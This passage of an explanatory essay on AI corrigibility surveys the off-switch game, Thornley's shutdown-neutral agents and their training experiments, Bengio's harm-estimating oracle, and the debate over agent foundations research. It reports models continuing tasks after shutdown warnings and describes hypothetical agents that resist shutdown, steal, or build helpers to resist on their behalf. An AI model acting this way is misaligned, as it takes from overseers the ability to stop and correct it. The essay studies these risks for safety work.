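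The robot would have no reason to protect a switch that gave it no information about whether its plan was good. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether its plan was good or bad, the value of waiting would lie between the values of acting and switching off, so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of those two itself.

### When does the robot stop deferring?

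Now suppose the robot has learned more about the person and gives the plan a 0.95 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.05 probability of being worth −20. The person also makes the wrong choice one time in five. Acting immediately is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Waiting is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4,

so the robot bypasses the person. It would wait only for someone who was wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. With the original probabilities, however, it would still wait for the person who is wrong one time in five, because waiting would be worth 3.2 and the best alternative is worth 0.

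Sometimes we would want the robot to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have disagreed about whether an agent learning to stop obeying is a strength of the approach or a flaw. Overruling a mistaken person does good if the robot's confidence is justified. But a robot that is confidently wrong will reason the same way, and that is when people most need the off switch. Designers can't solve this just by keeping the robot very unsure, because too much uncertainty makes a system perform badly, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out.

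*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how programming errors can remove a robot's incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory of robots that learn what a person wants by working with them.) Suppose the programmers forget that the plan could do harm. The robot considers only two possible values for the plan, +10 and +2, when the true value is −20, and it believes that the person presses the switch by mistake one time in five. A press is then equally likely under both values, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged when she presses it. Even after a hundred presses, the robot would still expect the plan to do good.

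The theorem about deferring is valid, but it assumes that the robot's prior includes the truth. Carey argues for systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module, which people have verified, is correct, rather than an entire prior and reward function. The theorem also assumes that the robot already aims to do what the person wants. Developers would have to instil that goal through training, and trained systems can learn goals other than the ones their rewards were supposed to teach.

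### Learning from imperfect choices

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the learning process to the game. The robot infers a person's utilities from a list of her past choices. She sometimes confuses options that are almost equally good. This is more realistic than the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), where an irrational person always tries to make things worse.

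They prove that if the person can make mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of her utilities. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that calculated even an approximate posterior sometimes did. Uncertainty is necessary for supervision in this model but not sufficient, since a person who makes enough mistakes still isn't worth consulting. They also find that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't ask even a perfect judge. People who want to keep supervising a system should therefore avoid penalising it for asking questions.

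This answers one worry about the original game, which had no account of how the robot would learn. It doesn't answer Carey's worry, because in Benavoli and colleagues' model both players know the distribution that the person's utilities come from, so the robot can't start with the wrong prior.

Their argument about incomplete preferences applies more directly to current practice. To train language models, developers often show people two answers and require them to pick one. Someone who can't decide between a kinder answer and a more thorough one may pick the first today and the second tomorrow. A system built on the assumption that her preferences are complete will treat the change as a mistake, and may rate her judgment as not worth waiting for. Benavoli and his co-authors would let people report that they can't compare the options, and would represent their preferences with several utility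 functions instead of one.

They propose a strict ranking for shutdown itself. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. A robot with an ordinary utility function that values obedience at 1,000 would disobey for the sake of a task worth 1,001, but under a strict ranking no task is valuable enough to justify disobeying. They deliberately break von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of disobeying would be acceptable in return for a better result.

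*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues for a similar design in a different way. It proves that no single reward function would make a reward-maximising agent meet five standard requirements for correctability in every environment where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. It therefore uses several reward functions and ranks those for safety above the one for the task.

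A strict ranking can have strange results when the robot is uncertain. If there is a tiny chance that it has missed an order to stop, reducing that chance by one in a billion outranks everything else it could do, so it may spend all its time checking for orders. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the required preference, to shut down if asked and to continue if not, is simple to describe but hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

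### An agent with no preference about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to make an agent accept shutdown even if its goals are bad. He regards this as a backup in case developers fail to give the agent good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

An agent with complete preferences can be neutral between a long life and a short one only if it finds them exactly equally good, where a "life" is everything the agent does before people shut it down. Adding even one paperclip to the long life would give a paperclip-maker a reason to resist shutdown, and adding one to the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. He calls this condition "Preferences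 Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). It requires a preference gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but much wider.

In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow people to shut it down or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 0 paperclips (10% likely) |
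| Long life | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |
| Average | 1.2 paperclips | 1.8 paperclips |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether its life is short or long. The only advantage of resisting is a greater chance of a long life, and the agent doesn't prefer long lives to short ones, so it allows shutdown.

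The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't use resources to change their probabilities. For example, someone who has no favourite among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Another assumption is that resisting shutdown sets back the agent's other goals at least a little. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because time and energy used to resist can't also go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that blocks the shutdown button by happening to build its factory on top of it. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

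An agent like this can still plan ahead. With some additional conditions, Thornley proves that it chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ over lengths of (expected utility of the option, given a life of that length).

Unlike ordinary expected utility, this formula leaves out how likely the agent is to run for each length of time. The agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when people will shut it down, even though it may know that it can. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or, if it is still running, $3 at the next step. Taking the $1 scores 1 if the agent is shut down before the next step and 1 if it isn't, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

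### Training experiments

To make an agent choose randomly between lengths, developers can reduce its reward each time it repeats a length and keep it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then can't alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to pick one at random and do as well as it can in the time available. An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested this method on very simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks that collect coins in a small grid and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

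The language models trained on 2,048 questions that offered a good or bad result in a short or long life. On new questions, the average probability of choosing a long life fell from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both almost always chose the better result for the length they picked. In the grid, agents trained with the new method also collected 11–18% more of the coins available to them in unfamiliar layouts than agents with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that choosing randomly kept the agents from adapting too closely to the layouts they had practised on.

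The more important test was whether the models would also stop paying to influence when they were shut down, since they had not been trained on such choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 62% before training to 30% afterwards, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. Before training, paying was each model's most probable answer to more than half the questions. After training, it was the most probable answer to less than 1% of the questions for Qwen and to none for Llama.

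This is encouraging evidence for the step from POST to not resisting, which Thornley's proof covers. But the proof concerns agents that never give anything up to influence their shutdown, and a model that does so 30% of the time would soon resist if it had many opportunities. Llama also learned something cruder than the researchers intended, because it became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. Both models are small, and they picked from lists of labelled options, which is much easier than working as an agent with tools. The researchers plan to test such agents next.

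### Problems with neutral agents

An agent that ignores its chance of being shut down can be reckless. Suppose its goal is to increase its user's bank balance, and it can either earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It could later earn another $100, but if it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down first. Honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3, but Thornley's agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it not to steal, which is a good answer when people can undo the harm.

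The agent may also resist if surviving would be evidence of its power. In the paperclip example, suppose an agent that resists and survives expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2, because its success would show how capable it is. Resisting is now worse in a short life (0 compared with 1) but better in a long one (10 compared with 3). The totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts, which would rarely succeed.

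A related problem is that the agent might arrange in advance for something else to resist its shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether its third step would earn $3 or nothing, and people will probably shut it down before that step if the $3 is available. The agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the $3 is available. This raises its average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves those in a short life unchanged, so it builds the robot if doing so costs little. Thornley expects such arrangements to use enough resources to deter the agent in most cases. The agent might also create other agents that lack its unusual preferences. A reply beneath the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST doesn't by itself guarantee against this, but adds that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would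 probably notice.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that such agents are much less useful than they could be. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but an agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An agent that has fully learned to choose randomly between lengths will press the button only half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand more coins. Cullen and her co-authors accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. The loss seems hard to avoid entirely, since an agent that would always extend its life for enough coins also has a motive to resist shutdown.

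Thorstad also doubts that people need to make this sacrifice. Thornley's theorem shows that agents with ordinary preferences will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but it assumes that they care about tampering with the button only for its effects. An agent that respected people's wishes would care about the tampering itself once they had asked it to stop. An urgent request would also be evidence that carrying on was dangerous. Thorstad's dog would like to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Even if developers can't make an AI do exactly what they want, he argues, it wouldn't necessarily ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

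The experiments offer some support to each side. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, continued solving problems in 88–95% of runs after a warning that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Telling the models to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated this behavior in o3 and GPT-5 but had much less effect on Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, all three complied. Clear instructions evidently matter a great deal, but in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, some newer models carried on after verifying a clear order. None of these tests involved a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about the case that Thorstad and Thornley disagree about most.

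### Estimating harm without pursuing a goal

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio et al., 2024) proposes leaving the agent as it is and adding a separate system. Before each action, this system estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant is choosing whether to open a valve. One theory of how the plant works has a posterior probability of 0.9 and gives a 0.1% chance of an accident if the valve is opened. Another has a posterior probability of 0.1 and gives a 30% chance. The Bayesian average is about 3.1%, but if the second theory is true, the real risk is almost ten times as high. A more cautious system would use the highest risk that any plausible theory gives, which is 30%. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real risk can't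 be higher than that.

The difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible. Some conceivable theory predicts a disaster for almost any action, so a system that considered every theory would block almost everything, while one that dismissed theories too readily might dismiss the true one. Bengio and his co-authors therefore base their guarantees on results that compare the true theory's posterior probability with those of its rivals.

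Such a guarantee can rest on a standard result about Bayesian updating. If the true theory has a prior of *w*, the chance that its posterior will ever fall below δ × *w* is at most δ, however much evidence arrives. In the urn game, if the first urn is on the table and its prior is 1/2, there is at most a 5% chance that unlucky draws will ever take its posterior below 2.5%. A system that keeps every theory with a posterior of at least δ × *w* will therefore keep the true one permanently with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the true theory is kept, the true risk of any action the agent might propose is no higher than the highest risk that the kept theories assign to it.

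This guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior, *w*, and the designers need to know roughly how large it is. If *w* is one in a million and they want 99% confidence, the system must consider theories with posteriors as low as one in 100 million. It will then block many safe actions until it has enough evidence to rule those theories out. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge this trade-off between confidence and precision. If the true theory isn't among the hypotheses, there is no guarantee. Carey found much the same weakness in the off-switch game.

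The calculation is also enormous. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible theories that answer just 100 yes-or-no questions about the plant, and the system would have to search them for the most alarming plausible one before every action. In practice, it would need a neural network to approximate the search, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's mistakes. If the network misses a serious danger in only one harmful plan out of 10,000, an agent that tries thousands of harmful plans is likely to find one that gets through, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

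*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases a larger proposal, Scientist AI, on this kind of prediction. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. People could use it for research or as a check on other AI agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

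Such a system is possible in principle, as Shah noted in the debate about coherence. But people can easily turn a good predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Predictions can also influence the events they describe. If a bank's customers hear a forecast that it will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that rewards forecasts for turning out to be accurate could therefore favour forecasts that make themselves come true, even if nobody intended the system to influence anything.

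Developers would also need to show that the system's probabilities are trustworthy outside simple test cases. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied the hypotheses and their priors. At the chemical plant, the system would have to come up with the competing hypotheses itself, including the hypothesis that opening the valve causes an accident.

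## Why do researchers disagree about the value of studying ideal agents?

A theorem about a safe Bayesian system can be valid even if nobody can build the system, so researchers who accept the theorems still disagree about whether proving more of them will make AI safer. They have argued about this for about a decade, mostly over the agent foundations work that began at MIRI.

### The case for starting with theory

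MIRI argued that foundational research would make later AI systems easier to align. In 2018 Yudkowsky defended this with an imaginary conversation among people who want to fly a rocket to the Moon but have never heard of Newton's laws. Some mathematicians ask how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle a perfectly round planet with no air. A visitor objects that real rockets aren't cannonballs and the real Earth has air. The mathematicians reply that anyone who can't solve the easy problem doesn't understand motion well enough to aim at the Moon.

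Theorists noticed some problems long before anyone could test for them. In 2014, years before language models could work as agents, Soares and Fallenstein were asking how to make an agent accept a shutdown button. Some models now keep working after verifying an order to stop, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives.

Supporters also expect idealised models to become more accurate as AI improves. Perfect play describes today's chess programs much better than it described those of the 1950s.

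Levine argues, more practically, that engineers can't train or test an AI for a property nobody has defined. Suppose a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit", and instead measures how long people stay on the site. Posts that make users angry or anxious may then score well. Similarly, checking an AI agent for dangerous goals requires a definition of "goal" that makes goals measurable.

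### Momentum or fitness?

The rocket story assumes that there are laws of intelligence to find. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted this in 2018. He gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove things about. He suspected that it was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness but can't define it so simply, because an animal's fitness depends on its whole body and its surroundings. A mind much cleverer than ours might still be so messy that describing it in terms of beliefs would leave out a great deal.

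One reader replied with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets move in circles because circles are simple, and the other that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the true orbits because they keep looking for an exact rule, which the second group has no reason to do. Ngo answered that planets are an unusually easy case, and that investors who want to know what makes start-ups succeed can learn a lot from trial and error but might waste years on elegant equations.

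Some defenders of the theory say they don't need a law as exact as Newton's, because researchers who were less confused about what a goal or a decision is might find it easier to notice and explain faults in an AI. In 2025 Ngo wrote that he now held something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

### Dewey's estimate

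Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, doubted that MIRI's theory would help make advanced AI safe. He led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant. He agreed that some design mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene once the AI was capable enough. But he gave only about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced systems. He gave a mature version a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe ones if researchers did little other work on the problem, but lowered this to about 10% because he expected them to do plenty.

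Dewey had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought it might be possible to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that this might not help anyone understand how the network fails. He preferred to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

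Dewey also counted the theory's lack of support among AI researchers against it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to assess five of MIRI's papers, and they mostly saw little potential to reduce the risks. This is weaker evidence, as Dewey partly conceded. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

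Much of Dewey's 25% estimate came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still neural networks, so by his own reasoning the estimate should now be lower. But he also said the estimate would be most likely to rise if he saw axioms applied to real systems, and there are now some partial examples. Cullen and colleagues trained language models to satisfy a condition from Thornley's theorem about shutdown, which covers only a small part of a model's behaviour.

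### Should the theorists run experiments?

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair gives his reasons for not running experiments. He wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test. He thinks current models don't display what he is studying. He compares his work to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians developed before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

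In a reply to the post, an anonymous commenter argued that people need experiments to find out whether mathematics describes anything real. The commenter said that we remember the abstract ideas that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Theorists could test their ideas on people and language models. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the commenter argued, there is little reason to trust it to describe the first dangerous AI, which Soares himself expects to be a tangled system with no clearly separate goal.

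Another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began with thought alone, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested and corrected them. This answer fits physics better than it fits Turing machines, since no experiment has corrected that theory, although people had to build computers to learn how useful it was.

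Altair replied that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He said he would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't yet have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

Nate Showell complained that the field makes no predictions about current or near-future AI, and compared it to string theory, where critics accuse researchers of choosing a subject that nobody can test. Altair said that he was trying to develop a theory that would make such predictions. This is hard to reconcile with his view that current models don't display what he is studying. If the theory will eventually make predictions about current models, they must display at least some of what he is studying, and experiments on them could be useful now.

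### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, answered Showell by citing his own prediction that language models, without special training, would do reasonably well at Solomonoff's task of predicting the output of an unknown program. He said this prediction had come true.

The evidence comes from a one-week project reported in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, 2025), which Wyeth described as an attempt to prove the idea wrong. He produced 10,000 strings of 0s and 1s by running random programs for a limited time. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, had used this kind of data to train networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Wyeth instead tested versions of GPT-2, old OpenAI models trained on ordinary web text. He measured how much probability each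 model gave to the correct next digit.

The GPT-2 models easily beat simple statistical programs that predict each digit from the few before it. They did almost as well as a network Wyeth trained on random programs, but he trained it for only about a tenth as long as Google DeepMind trained its own network.

The prediction could have failed, so this result partly answers Showell. But it doesn't distinguish Solomonoff's theory from rival explanations. One reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that even a crude search for patterns would do fairly well if it could express enough of them. Larger GPT-2 models also didn't consistently do better, although they may have had a slight advantage on long strings. Wyeth concluded that it was still unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff's predictor or do something else that happens to work.

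*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tests the reverse question, whether learning from random computation helps a model predict real text. A string of random characters has no pattern to learn, but running it through a neural network with random connections produces output that does. Bloem trained models on about 20 million such outputs, then tested them on real data, including Wikipedia and computer code. The models predicted this data better than a statistical program that used up to five previous characters, and larger models did better. When Bloem trained one of the models further on Wikipedia or Linux source code, it also learned faster than a model starting from scratch.

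But Bloem's models failed to beat the statistical program on most of the artificial tests. One test repeatedly gave six random digits followed by the same six in reverse, a pattern that a universal predictor would soon learn. The experiment supports the idea that some patterns are common to many kinds of data, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to predict as Solomonoff's theory requires.

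Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue on theoretical grounds that large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether Solomonoff's predictor is a suitable ideal for machine learning at all. He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no predictor a computer can run will succeed on every sequence a computer can produce. For any such predictor, someone could write a program that always prints whichever digit the predictor considers less likely. The program's output follows a fixed rule, but the predictor never learns it.

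Even a good approximation might not make a good agent, because an agent that plans with a flawed predictor tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overrates. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates a worst case for a predictor whose error in training averages only 0.01 bits (a unit of prediction error) per episode more than the ideal's. All the extra error could come from one kind of environment that makes up a thousandth of the training episodes, where it would average 10 bits per episode. If the agent then takes some action 50 times as often as in the training data, the extra error could reach 500 bits.

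Suwandi also proves more encouraging results for agents that rarely enter situations their training covered poorly. But these results assume that the predictor is close to the ideal on average, and Suwandi notes that the work connecting language models with Solomonoff's predictor doesn't establish that any model in use meets this condition.

### Who does the work now?

MIRI shifted its focus to policy and public communication in 2024 and closed its agent foundations team. In August of that year, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, announced that he was leaving and looking for funding.

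Smaller groups and individuals have continued the research. The *Agent Foundations* list on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, includes posts about a fellowship run by Altair's group, Dovetail, and about a 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University. An organisation called AIXI Labs announced itself in July 2026, and between April and September Kosoy published three papers on predicting sequences.

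Levine hopes to recruit mathematicians from outside this community, and offers them open problems that require no experience in AI safety. One problem uses the earlier game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate, but here the agents are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although one might expect them to wait for each other forever.

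The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, both programs will eventually find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof.

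A real program can't search for proofs forever, but two FairBots that only search up to a certain proof length will still cooperate if that limit is high enough. Levine's problem is to find out how high it must be. The answer would help to show whether real AI systems could cooperate in this way. A low limit would make such cooperation more practical, but AI systems might also use it to collude against people.

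### What would settle the argument?

The two sides disagree about how the first AI systems that could cause a catastrophe will behave. If such systems pursue goals consistently, theorems about ideal agents should describe them fairly well. Evidence from current models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer circular preferences, but Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models didn't reliably respond more sensibly when an option improved. Supporters therefore can't assume that the theory will become more accurate as models become more capable.

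Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from weaker systems first. Altair draws a comparison with nuclear physics, where scientists got detonations mostly right on the first try. This comparison is persuasive if a dangerous AI will behave in ways that no earlier system did. But if the same faults appear earlier in a milder form, researchers can study them directly and correct their theories as they go.

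A theory that needs several more years will be of little use if dangerous systems arrive sooner, unless people slow AI development. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair wrote that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining him, though he thought he personally was better suited to theory.
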